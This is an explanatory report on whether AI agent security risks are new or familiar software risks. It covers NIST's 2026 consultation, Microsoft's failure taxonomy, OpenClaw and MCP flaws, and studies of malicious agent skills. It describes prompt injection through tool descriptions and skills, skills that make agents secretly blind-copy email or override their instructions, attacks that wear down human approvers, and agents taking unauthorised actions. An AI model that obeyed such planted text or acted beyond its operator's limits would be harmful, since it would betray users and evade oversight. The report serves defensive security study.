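# Are AI Agent Risks New, or Familiar Software Risks at Larger Scale?

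## AI agents, third-party code and the claim that their risks are the same

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer). People give agents jobs that used to need a person at a keyboard, such as fixing a bug, sorting an inbox or chasing an unpaid bill. To do these jobs, an agent needs access to files, accounts and passwords, and it can do damage with that access. Some security specialists think an agent is just another piece of software from an outside supplier, and that the measures that protect a company from bad software also protect it from a bad agent. Others think those measures rely on assumptions about software that don't hold for agents.

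### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A model alone cannot open a file or move money. Ordinary software around it, called scaffolding or a harness, gives the model its instructions and a list of available tools, and runs a tool when the model outputs a request for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used voluntary security guidelines, uses much the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system is at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it to take "a range of discretionary actions". CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, compares the model to a brain without a body and the agent to a worker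 who has the use of that brain.

For example, a householder might tell an agent to pay the plumber. The scaffolding combines the operating company's standing instructions, a list of tools with short descriptions, and the householder's request into one block of text. The model processes the block and outputs a request to search the mailbox for "plumber". The scaffolding runs the search, adds the results to the end of the block and calls the model again. If the results include an invoice for £180 and a later reminder for £210, the model might open both, check the bank statement in case the householder has already paid, and then either make the payment or stop and confirm the right amount with the householder. In each round, the model chooses an action based on all the text so far and receives the result. This continues until it writes a final answer instead of requesting a tool, or the scaffolding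 stops it.

Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. The programmer of a conventional bill-paying program has to decide beforehand what happens when two invoices disagree, whereas here the model selects a response during the task and may select a different one next time. The model also receives the plumber's emails in the same block of text as the householder's request, so it can treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a submission to NIST from the AI search company Perplexity, describes plain text as functioning like code in these systems, because text influences which tools the model calls.

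Agents vary considerably in what they can access. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the large AI developers, distinguishes conversational assistants that can run code and connect to outside services, browsing agents that use the open web, and coding agents that work inside a developer's environment. Some systems contain many agents, one of which assigns parts of a task to others. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. NIST excluded chatbots from its request, which covered systems whose actions make lasting changes outside themselves.

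### The risks of third-party code

Third-party code is software written by someone else that an organisation runs with some of its own access. It includes the accounting package a firm buys, the browser extension an employee installs, and the free libraries the firm's programmers build on. It carries four risks, and security teams have an established response to each.

The most common risk in third-party code is an exploitable flaw. A developer makes an honest mistake, say in the part of a program that checks passwords, and an outsider discovers that a certain input gets past the check. The safeguard is a patch. The developer corrects the faulty code, tests the fix and releases it, and customers install it before too many attackers learn how to exploit the flaw.

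Malicious packages are harmful from the start. An attacker publishes a library that looks useful, perhaps under a name one letter away from a popular one, and waits for programmers to install it. Organisations defend against this by vetting components before using them. They read the code or scan it automatically, and check who published it.

A compromised update makes a safe component malicious after it has been vetted. The attacker takes over a developer's account or the machine that builds the software, and the next release carries the attacker's code to everyone who already trusts the product. Digital signatures help by showing that a release came from the real publisher. Version pinning also helps, by keeping users on one exact version until somebody has examined the next.

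Excess access makes the other three worse. If a program that formats dates can also read the payroll, which it has no need to do, a flaw in the program can expose everyone's salary. The safeguard is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. Developers often enforce this rule with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and other programs the component can reach.

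Least privilege and sandboxing can be applied to code that nobody trusts or even understands. Li and colleagues trace how this approach developed. Desktop systems such as Windows trusted the applications that users installed and defended them against hostile data from the internet. Phones had to run apps from unknown developers, so Android and iOS put each app in a sandbox and made it ask for permission to reach anything else. The industry therefore had years of practice at running untrusted code before agents arrived.

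### The reduction argument

That practice is the basis of what may be called the reduction argument, the claim that agent hazards are known third-party code risks, perhaps at larger scale, and need no new kind of safeguard. Many companies already act on it. Sacra's *AI Agents Treated as Software* quotes an anonymous security chief at a Fortune 500 company who puts agents through the same security, licensing and legal review as "any other software purchase, acquisition, or build". A vendor-sponsored column, Cybersecurity Dive's *Understanding the failed gate*, makes the argument most bluntly. It says that specialists in supplier risk worked out long ago how to ask who has access, what they can do, how anyone would know, and what happens when it fails, but applied those questions only to vendors and forgot about agents. The sponsorship is a reason for some care, but the argument does not depend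 on who makes it.

A careless version treats an agent as a program like any other and therefore as predictable. That is easy to refute, and the argument does not need it. The scholarly version starts from the opposite end. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), security researchers with decades of work on operating systems, networks and formal methods propose that engineers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce every security property outside it. An operating system already deals with running programs this way. It does not ask what a program intends; it checks each request to open a file or a network connection against a rule. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

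1. An agent consists of software that other people wrote (a model, scaffolding and tools), and an organisation runs it with some of its own access. It is third-party code.
2. Organisations already run third-party code that they can neither fully inspect nor fully predict. Their strongest safeguards work from outside the component and do not depend on its good behaviour.
3. A model affects the world only through tools, accounts and networks, and ordinary software controls every one of these. Whatever the model produces, a harmful action has to pass a point where an ordinary control can stop it.
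4. Every way in which an agent comes to do harm is a case of a flawed component, a malicious component, a compromised update or excess access, and each of these has a safeguard.
5. Agents may be more numerous, faster and better connected than other software. That changes how much protection an organisation needs, and how quickly, but not the kind of protection.
6. So agent hazards are third-party code risks, perhaps at larger scale, and they need no new kind of safeguard.

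A fair amount of evidence supports this claim. Li and colleagues discuss a 2026 attack on a local agent in which one click by the user let the attacker run commands on the user's machine. The attack involved no decision by a language model. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for logging in to online services, considers the most pressing threat to agent systems to be people giving agents their own passwords, keys and session cookies, which it describes as "not a novel technical exploit". Logs then cannot show whether the person or the agent did something. This combines excess access with poor record-keeping, which security teams knew was a mistake long before agents existed.

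The first two premises look safe. The third is nearly true by definition, but it is weaker than it seems. A control at the right point can stop a harmful payment only if something distinguishes it from a useful one, and when the householder has authorised the agent to pay bills, both look like a payment. Least privilege has the same problem, because somebody must know what a component's task needs before they can limit its access to that. This is easy for a date formatter but difficult for an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that with a language model "there is no program" whose function would tell an administrator which permissions to grant, and that in practice an agent typically has access to all its tools all the time, whether or not its task needs them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also concedes that agents may themselves exploit the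 systems that confine them, which premise 3 has to account for.

The argument depends most on premise 4. This premise is a claim of completeness, so one clear case of harm that involves no flaw, malice, tampering or needless access would refute it. Premise 5 is harder to refute, because almost any difference can be described as a difference of degree. For example, a thousand-fold increase in speed can be called a matter of scale, even though it stops a safeguard from working if a human has to read an alert.

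### Familiar, scaled or novel

It helps to classify agent risks by whether existing safeguards still work, rather than by whether the hazards look new. A risk is familiar if its existing safeguard works on agents as it does on ordinary software. For example, if a password leaks from an agent's configuration file, the owner can change the password. A risk is scaled if its safeguard still works in principle but is strained by volume, speed or reach, as when a team that can vet ten add-ons a week faces ten thousand. A risk is novel if its safeguard depends on an assumption that agents break, so adding staff or working faster would not make the safeguard effective.

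The safeguards for third-party code rest on at least five assumptions.

1. Reviewed code shows what will run. Vetting depends on this. An inspector reads a component and approves it, and a signature or a pinned version then ensures that the approved thing is the thing that runs.
2. A system can keep data apart from commands. A name that a customer types into a web form must never act as an order to the database behind the form, and web security consists in large part of making sure that it never does.
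3. Past tests predict later behaviour. A company that tests a program in March and changes nothing expects the same program in April. Patching relies on this too, since a developer confirms a fix by repeating the input that used to cause the failure.
4. A refused action ends the attempt. A program that asks for a forbidden file gets an error message, and then it stops, crashes or carries on without the file. Permissions and sandboxes do most of their work at this moment.
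5. Harm implies a defect, an intruder or a misuser. Incident response starts by looking for one of them, because the remedy is to patch the defect, shut out the intruder or deal with the misuser.

This test was devised for this report. Neither NIST nor any other organisation in the debate uses these three labels or this list of five, and a different list might change how a risk is labelled. The list does overlap with specialists' concerns. Li and colleagues name the separation of code and data, the boundaries of authority and the predictability of execution as core assumptions that agents change. They add an assumption about people. Desktop security gives human users wide powers because most mean well, fear of being caught deters many of the rest, and everybody acts fairly slowly. An agent with a user's powers acts at machine speed, and the threat of dismissal can't deter it.

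A defender of the reduction argument can reasonably reply that ordinary software never satisfied the five assumptions perfectly either. Computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, which Li and colleagues consider the root cause of many classic security holes. Complicated programs sometimes fail one day and work the next for reasons nobody finds. Human intruders keep trying after the first error message. So a risk should count as novel only if an assumption fails in the normal running of agents, not just occasionally, and the repair engineers use when it fails in ordinary software is missing. Drawing that line will sometimes take judgement, especially between scaled and novel risks.

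Least privilege shows how small the difference between a familiar safeguard and a new one can be. Older practice fixed a program's permissions at installation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the principle but calls for permissions that widen and narrow as the agent's task changes, with explicit authorisation for any extra access. Some readers will see this as the old safeguard with better engineering, and others as a new kind of control because it has to follow the meaning of a task from minute to minute. Most public disagreement about agents is of this kind, and the people involved agree more than their slogans suggest.

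### What NIST asked and what it heard

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the question to the public on 8 January 2026. The NIST request set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms or memory handling, and concentrated on risks that come from the machine-learning model itself. It divided these into three groups. The first is attacks that feed the model hostile data, either during training or in use. The second is models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted deliberately. The third is models that nobody has tampered with but that still do harm, for instance by meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. This last group is a problem for the reduction argument because the usual list of third-party code risks covers faulty and malicious software but has no obvious place for such models.

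Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported more than 930 submissions by the March deadline. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted over 80 of them as substantive. The most common request in these, made by Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations among others, was that NIST extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Yet the comments also described agents as categorically different from traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine variable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and long chains of action at machine speed.

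A company can believe that agents pose new risks and still want guidance on those risks added to the frameworks it already follows. The software association BSA told NIST of four threats it considers unique to agents, including behaviour that varies too much for rule-based controls and switching between tools in ways that defeat fixed policies. TechNet, another trade group, wrote of "distinct security challenges" and in the same submission asked NIST to put its agent guidance into existing publications.

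Opinions in the comments deserve somewhat less weight as evidence. NIST had announced that it was interested in novel risks, and it first asked which threats were "unique" to agents, so a respondent who thought there were none had little reason to write at length. Some respondents also have a financial interest in the outcome. A firm that already complies with NIST's frameworks has less work to do if new guidance builds on them, and a firm that sells identity systems for agents gains if NIST decides that agents need their own identities. Wallsten and Lam observe that several of the companies asking for agent identity are promoting their own designs as the foundation.

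According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its submission, the Cybersecurity Coalition, which represents companies that build and secure these systems, described agentic AI as "an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm". That phrase compares agents with earlier AI and leaves open how either compares with ordinary software. The Coalition wanted new work to concentrate on what makes agents unique. One of its themes was where agentic systems break traditional assumptions, under which it discussed human oversight of systems that act at speed and the need to explain what a model did and why. The Coalition came closer to treating AI risks as familiar software risks in its comments on an earlier NIST paper. According to the Center's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros*, the Coalition commented that AI brings new challenges, but that advances in AI do not in themselves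 necessarily require organisations to change their approach to cybersecurity fundamentally.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took the other side in its submission, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026). Hayum and colleagues grant that many of the underlying questions, including access control, are old, but they argue that agents change what has to be trusted. A company trusts a payroll program to carry out the tax rules as written, but if it lets an agent pay invoices, it also has to trust the agent to tell a genuine invoice from a doubtful one. They write that trust must extend "beyond a system's execution to its judgment", and they think the field has no mature framework for that.

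Hayum and colleagues support the point with four contrasts. Explicit logic specifies what traditional software does, while an agent's behaviour emerges from billions of numerical parameters. Investigators can trace a software failure to particular lines of code, which a model doesn't have. A compromised program usually leaves evidence that someone can inspect, whereas a compromised agent may only produce slightly wrong work. Developers can also patch a program and confirm that the patch worked, but after retraining a model they can't be sure that a weakness is gone or that the fix holds in other settings. This comparison makes traditional software look better than it is. Hayum and colleagues say that traditional programs have boundaries developers can test exhaustively, but nobody tests a large program exhaustively. The contrast about patching holds up better than the rest, because even a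 badly written program has a faulty line that somebody can change without altering the others.

Elsewhere in the docket, the dispute depends on which part of an agent a respondent has in mind. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) accepts that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and the environment it works in, but holds that the model and its harness present risks those controls were not designed for. It therefore accepts premise 3 of the reduction argument but denies that this settles the matter. CCC and CRA (2026), two bodies that represent computing researchers, go further and judge existing security frameworks too immature to deal with adaptive, autonomous systems. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) focuses on agents that nobody has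 attacked, in the expectation that most respondents would write about attackers. In its experiments, these agents behaved differently from one run to the next. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm.

In May 2026, NIST published its own account of the comments as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, and equally wide agreement that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but "will require adaptation". This counts against both the claim that nothing about agents is new and the view that the old principles should be thrown away. It leaves open how much has to change, since "adaptation" might mean a longer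 checklist or a safeguard that nobody has built.

### Novel compared with what

A year earlier, in April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures. The team drew on its attacks on Microsoft's agents, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy classifies failures as novel or existing, and as security or safety failures. Security failures damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, while safety failures harm users or society, for example by giving some people worse service than others.

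Microsoft's taxonomy counts a failure as novel if nobody has observed it in generative AI systems that are not agents, and as existing if it has already appeared in other AI systems, even when agents make it more likely or more damaging. The 2025 version therefore classed prompt injection through outside content as an existing failure, because it also affects chatbots, although many of NIST's respondents named it as the leading threat to agents. Because the taxonomy compares agents with other AI systems rather than with third-party code, its counts of novel and existing failures don't support either side of the reduction argument.

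The revision of June 2026, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes, rests on firmer ground. The first version had been largely a forecast. By the second, the team had spent twelve months attacking agents in actual use, and the results had confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. Agents had also spread quickly in the meantime, along with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The team added seven categories:

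- supply-chain compromise through the components that an agent consumes
- hijacking of the agent's goal by instructions that resemble part of its task
- false claims of authority between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- gradual contamination of a long session
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of the agent's internal design

The entry on supply chains is the most relevant to third-party code. A traditional supply-chain attack delivers malicious code inside a component that the victim installs or relies on. In the agent version, a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour, and no program file changes. Microsoft calls this novel because the point of attack did not exist until agents began to read tool descriptions from outside registries. But most of the remedies it prescribes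 would be familiar to any supply-chain specialist: an inventory of every component, signatures, checks on where a component came from, and pinned versions. Its advice to treat natural-language tool descriptions as code is close to the reduction argument.

Safeguards for third-party code only partly carry over to descriptions written in English for a model. Pinning works equally well on both, because any change to the file can be detected. Review is less certain to work, because a reviewer can read a whole description and still not know what a model will do in response. Another of the new categories is also only partly new. Microsoft compares an agent that lies about its permissions to get help from a more powerful one to the confused deputy, an old problem in which someone tricks a program with legitimate authority into using that authority on their behalf. In the agent case, according to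 Microsoft, the trick works through language instead of system calls.

The red team's findings also give a reason not to rank dangers by their novelty. Its members most consistently exploited the human approval step, where a person must confirm an action before the agent takes it. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The 2025 taxonomy had listed this weakness among the existing failures.

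The latest official statement is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2026, chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where the January request had "AI", but the definition of an agent is almost unchanged. *Key Practices* follows the familiar frameworks throughout and recommends least privilege, restricted networks and rehearsed responses. It also introduces a term those frameworks lack, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Harm from prompt injection or a planted backdoor does not count as the agent's own doing, because somebody did instruct it.

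The three agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. Their examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders, and the exploitation of a human's mistake in setting up the system. A defender of the reduction argument could say that the last example fits it, since a bad configuration is a defect, but the first two are harder to fit. The agencies have long experience of defects, intruders and misusers, and still found that they needed a term for an event that may involve none of them. This is evidence against the assumption that harm always implies one of the three, though a definition is weaker evidence than an actual case.

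NIST has not finished separating new AI agent risks from familiar ones. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), with a new index of attacks on agentic systems, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The draft covers only attacks, so it leaves out harm that an agent causes without an attacker.

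## Software flaws and malicious add-ons in agent systems

The argument that agent risks are familiar software risks is strongest for flaws in the ordinary software around a model. People, or coding agents working for them, wrote the scaffolding, tool servers and control panels, often in a hurry, and made the usual programming mistakes. Add-ons are harder to classify because many consist mainly of written instructions for the model, which security teams have little practice inspecting.

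### Flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, connects to messaging apps and other accounts, and can run shell commands. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 as Clawdbot. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* reports that it was so popular by the end of January 2026 that some American shops ran out of the small Apple computers people liked to run it on. That month, security auditors identified 512 vulnerabilities in it, eight of them critical.

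Microsoft counts CVE-2026-25253 among the 512. (A CVE number marks an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws.) According to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant*, which credits the discovery to the security firm DepthFirst, an attacker could trick a user into visiting a malicious website, obtain the token that logs the user in to their own copy of OpenClaw, and use the token to take over that copy. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, and on 2 February the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium issued a *Warning* (2026) telling users to patch immediately.

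CVE-2026-25157 is an even more traditional flaw. When OpenClaw could not open a project folder on another machine, it inserted the folder's name into a shell command that printed an error message. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25157*, the program did not first neutralise characters that have a special meaning to the shell, so an attacker who could choose the name could also run a command, which is known as command injection. GitLab lists a similar flaw in how OpenClaw stored login tokens on Macs, along with the fix. The developers stopped building a shell command out of the token and passed it to the storage program as a literal value, so the shell no longer interprets it.

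Many more fixes followed, all of them ordinary patches. BeyondMachines' *Over 60 security vulnerabilities resolved in AI assistant OpenClaw* advised users to move to version 2026.2.14 or later, after the developers had patched most of the 67 issues listed by Germany's CERT-Bund. By May, *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a post on flyingpenguin, a personal blog hostile to OpenClaw, counted 433 patched CVEs. Subtracting these totals from the 512 would not show how many flaws remain, because auditors, national agencies and the CVE catalogue count different things and their lists overlap to an unknown extent.

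Patches did not help owners who had left their agents open to the internet. Kaspersky describes a researcher who searched for public OpenClaw installations in late January and found nearly a thousand that required no login. By default, the program trusted any connection that came from the same computer. Some owners had placed another server in front of it to pass on outside requests, and OpenClaw treated these as local. One researcher who got in this way could read months of chats, copy keys for several other services, and run commands with full administrator rights. Microsoft says more than 1,800 installations were leaking keys and passwords in the first week. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports a much larger figure from the rating firm SecurityScorecard, which counted installations with known flaws as well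 as those with bad settings.

An owner in this position has to close the connection and replace every key, as people have had to do after leaving databases open. An agent's owner can lose more, though, because an agent's usefulness comes from having many accounts in one place.

### Flaws in MCP software

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, such as a tool for searching a company's customer records or posting to a chat channel. Microsoft reports that researchers registered 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a blog post from a company that sells MCP security, summarises an analysis of these CVEs by Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee. He found that roughly 60 percent came from command injection, the same mistake as in OpenClaw's error message.

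Later work found much the same thing. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 public MCP server projects. The exploitable flaws they found were mostly database injection, remote code execution and access to files outside the permitted folder. Only 4.1 percent of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable, which is a reason to treat any large raw count of flaws with some caution, perhaps including OpenClaw's 512. Adversa AI reviewed three MCP flaws from August 2026 and noted that all were classic web flaws and none involved a model. One project's developers fixed theirs with a single code change.

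*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers in operation instead of reading their code. Its researchers confirmed 640 production servers on the public internet in July 2026 and probed 414 of them, finding 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the 414, 91.8 percent did not use OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program limited access to an account. Those servers were not necessarily insecure, since a server can check its users by other means or may offer nothing that needs protecting. The researchers also counted 687 tools that offered shell commands without access controls, which is stronger evidence of a security problem.

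Some flaws are hard to patch because they come from the protocol itself. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces a family of command-execution flaws to a decision Anthropic made when designing MCP. Each product built on the protocol therefore needs its own fix, and for some products in OX's list of ten CVEs, the only recorded status is that the flaw has been reported. Pico (2026), who keeps a timeline of MCP disclosures, writes that the protocol's maintainers have declined to change the design. Insecure defaults in widely used standards are a familiar problem, though, and the remedy is known even when the people who could apply it disagree about whether they should.

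CVE counts are biased in favour of the reduction argument, because the catalogue exists to record software faults and so mostly contains them. According to the summary of Kjoelen's analysis, several of the largest MCP breaches involved no classic code flaw, because the systems operated as designed and the model followed text that an attacker had planted. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) needed a separate category for gaps in the protocol, alongside poor input checking and poor access control, to sort just 24 CVEs. The totals also depend on how entries are counted. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that a search for MCP entries returned 116 results, of which only 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers. The CVE record is good evidence that the code in agent systems has familiar flaws, but it can't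 show that agent systems have no other kind.

### The same theft in code and in English

Malicious package updates, which supply-chain specialists have dealt with for years, have also reached agents. A third-party package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through the commercial mail service Postmark. Its early releases worked as users expected, but in September 2025 the publisher released a version with an added line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, and anyone who compared the two versions could see the new line.

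An attacker can use a skill to commit the same theft without any code. A skill is an agent add-on that bundles written instructions with optional scripts. The instructions are in a text file called SKILL.md, which begins with a short description of the skill's purpose. When a session starts, the agent reads the descriptions of all its installed skills. If a user's request matches one of them, the agent reads the rest of that file and follows it, running any bundled scripts as instructed. It does this with the user's own access to files and accounts, unless it is sandboxed.

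*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose text told the agent to blind-copy messages to an outside address, without asking the user's permission or mentioning the copy in conversation. The result is the same as with postmark-mcp, but a scanner that looks for harmful code would find nothing, while a person who read the file would notice at once. Whether familiar safeguards work on skills therefore depends a good deal on who or what reviews the skills, and on how many there are to review.

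### How many skills are malicious

Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent in October 2025, and by January 2026 two public registries listed more than 98,000 skills between them. By October, one registry alone had collected more than 2.27 million skill files, according to *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Publishing a skill took little more than uploading a text file, and at first nobody checked the uploads.

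Kaspersky reports that between 27 January and 1 February 2026 attackers published more than 230 malicious skills on GitHub and on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Most posed as trading bots, financial assistants or similar tools, and their long, professional-looking documentation asked users to install a helper program that stole passwords, cloud credentials and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Koi Security named the campaign ClawHavoc and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about one in eight. Other companies looked at different collections on different dates and reported figures from 76 to 1,184.

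Liu and colleagues wanted a count that separated real malice from clumsy programming. They collected 98,380 skills from the two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026, and narrowed them down in stages:

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords, sending data to an outside server or telling the agent to ignore its user. A language model helped to judge the written text. This left 4,287 candidates.
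2. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords, and recorded its files, network connections and system activity. Some kind of warning sign appeared in 762.
3. Two researchers independently examined all 762, comparing what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16 percent of the original collection, far below the rate on ClawHub at the height of the campaign. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

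The figure is a lower bound, and the true total may be much higher. Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 93.2 percent of these contained dormant triggers, code or instructions that act only under conditions the one-minute test did not produce. If the same proportion held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,850 more suspect skills, nearly 25 times the confirmed number. But nobody saw those skills do any harm. Among the skills that set off a warning in the second stage and that reviewers then cleared, most were legitimate tools with alarming features, such as password managers and security-testing programs. The true total is probably somewhere between the confirmed number and the higher estimate, but the study doesn't show where.

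A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1 percent. Each imitated a different brand, but all used the same template, with 26 identical lines. The actor assured users that the skill never transmitted their credentials, while the installation instructions downloaded and ran a program from the actor's server. Any percentage calculated from the 157 skills partly reflects the methods of this one person or group.

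### Prose as packaging for ordinary malware

Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful techniques in the 157 skills, which they somewhat misleadingly call vulnerabilities, since someone put them there on purpose. Of these, 84.2 percent were in SKILL.md files, only 8.5 percent were in executable scripts, and most of the rest were in configuration files. Liu and colleagues conclude that written documentation is the main attack surface, and that scanners built for code miss most of it.

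Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *MalSkillBench*. They collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub and found almost no attacks through planted instructions among them.

The two studies are consistent once we separate where a technique was found from what it did. Liu and colleagues' 84.2 percent is the share of techniques found in SKILL.md files. When they sorted techniques by purpose, only 209 of the 632 were attacks on the agent's instructions. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md files, at least 323 of the 532 techniques in those files did something else, such as fetching a program from the internet and running it. Guo and colleagues also found many conventional attacks. Of their 703 skills, 607 (86.3 percent) required the user or the agent to install a helper program as a fake prerequisite, and that program was ordinary malware.

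Most real attacks used English text to get conventional malicious software onto a computer. Much of that text was aimed at people. Kaspersky describes victims of the first campaign following an installation guide and running the malware themselves, a trick that works just as well on people who have never used an agent. The trick is more reliable when an agent reads the guide and installs the same program without asking, because the attacker no longer has to persuade anyone.

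The boundary between the categories is somewhat unclear. Guo and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with a fake prerequisite, but report almost no prompt injection in a sample full of fake prerequisites. Their count makes sense if they use the term only for text that aims to change how the agent behaves, and counted text that merely delivers malware as malware. On that reading, 12 of the 703 skills, or 1.7 percent, attacked the agent itself. One rewrote the agent's statement of purpose and told it to spread the new version to other agents. Another dictated how the agent could reply and forbade it to explain what it was doing.

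Liu and colleagues found a larger share. They describe 110 of their 157 skills as data thieves, which download and run outside code. They describe another 16, or 10.2 percent, as agent hijackers, which override the agent's instructions and mostly don't use outside code. The hijackers include the email skill and a skill for the messaging service Slack that barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

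Both proportions depend on a few prolific criminals. Two accounts published 81 percent of Guo and colleagues' sample. Without those accounts, the share of attacks on the agent itself could be as high as 9 percent. Liu and colleagues' share could reach 22 percent if the brand imitator were excluded. So although few malicious skills attack the agent's instructions, a larger share of the people who write malicious skills may do so.

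### Vetting a mixture of code and prose

Marketplaces normally scan for malicious uploads. To test the scanners, Guo and colleagues needed examples of attacks that criminals had hardly tried, so they made their own. They took techniques from known malicious Python packages and collections of prompt injections, then used a language model with its safety training removed to insert them into copies of harmless skills. A coding agent ran each result in a sandbox while monitoring software recorded files, processes and network connections. Guo and colleagues kept a skill only if the intended behaviour appeared. Attacks on an agent's instructions often leave no such record, so a different model judged those from the agent's replies. It also accepted cases in which the agent noticed the attack and refused. The finished benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills: 3,214 made this way, the 703 from ClawHub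 and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. It also has 4,000 popular skills that they treat as harmless.

The best scanner was the full version of Sentry Skill Scanner, which has a language model read the instructions and scripts together. In the results tables of *MalSkillBench*, its recall (the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches) was 98.4 percent on the whole benchmark, 99.8 percent on code injection and 97.6 percent on prompt injection. The paper's abstract contradicts these tables by saying that the strongest detector had a recall of 98.4 percent on code injection and then collapsed on prompt injection. Competing scanners did have much lower recall on prompt injection than on code injection. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, fell from 99.2 to 74.8 percent, and Cisco's scanner fell from 96.5 to 83.1 percent with a language model and from 46.9 to 18.7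 percent without one.

| Scanner | Built for | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry (full) | skills | 98.4% | 937 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | skills | 86.6% | 620 |
| VirusTotal | files in general | 21.6% | 4 |
| OSSGadget | software packages | 97.3% | 3,587 |
| SAP-DT | software packages | 99.5% | 3,858 |
| GuardDog | software packages | 15.4% | 49 |
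| Attention Tracker | prompt injection | 100.0% | 4,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | unsafe text | 12.9% | 6 |

Older scanners did badly when Guo and colleagues reused them on agent skills. OSSGadget and SAP-DT, which look for malicious software packages, caught nearly all the malicious skills but also flagged about nine in ten harmless ones. GuardDog raised few false alarms but missed most attacks. Tools made to detect prompt injection also either raised too many false alarms or missed too many attacks. Combining the two kinds of scanner didn't help. Flagging a skill when either scanner raised an alarm added up their false positives, while requiring both to agree let most attacks through or left most of the false alarms in place. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the same behavior can be harmless or malicious depending on the skill's purpose. A skill that uploads files to a server may be backing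 them up or stealing them, and the only way to tell is to check whether the upload fits the job the skill claims to do.

Zhao and colleagues describe a skill of this kind. It edits PowerPoint presentations, and one of its steps tells the agent always to run a backup script, which sends the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks like good practice, and the script looks like a routine upload. The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, an academic project on automating skill attacks, so a researcher may have written this skill rather than a thief. Zhao and colleagues' scanner treats the written instructions as code. It uses a language model to translate them into simple program statements, joins these to the bundled scripts, and applies fixed rules to trace how data moves through the whole skill.

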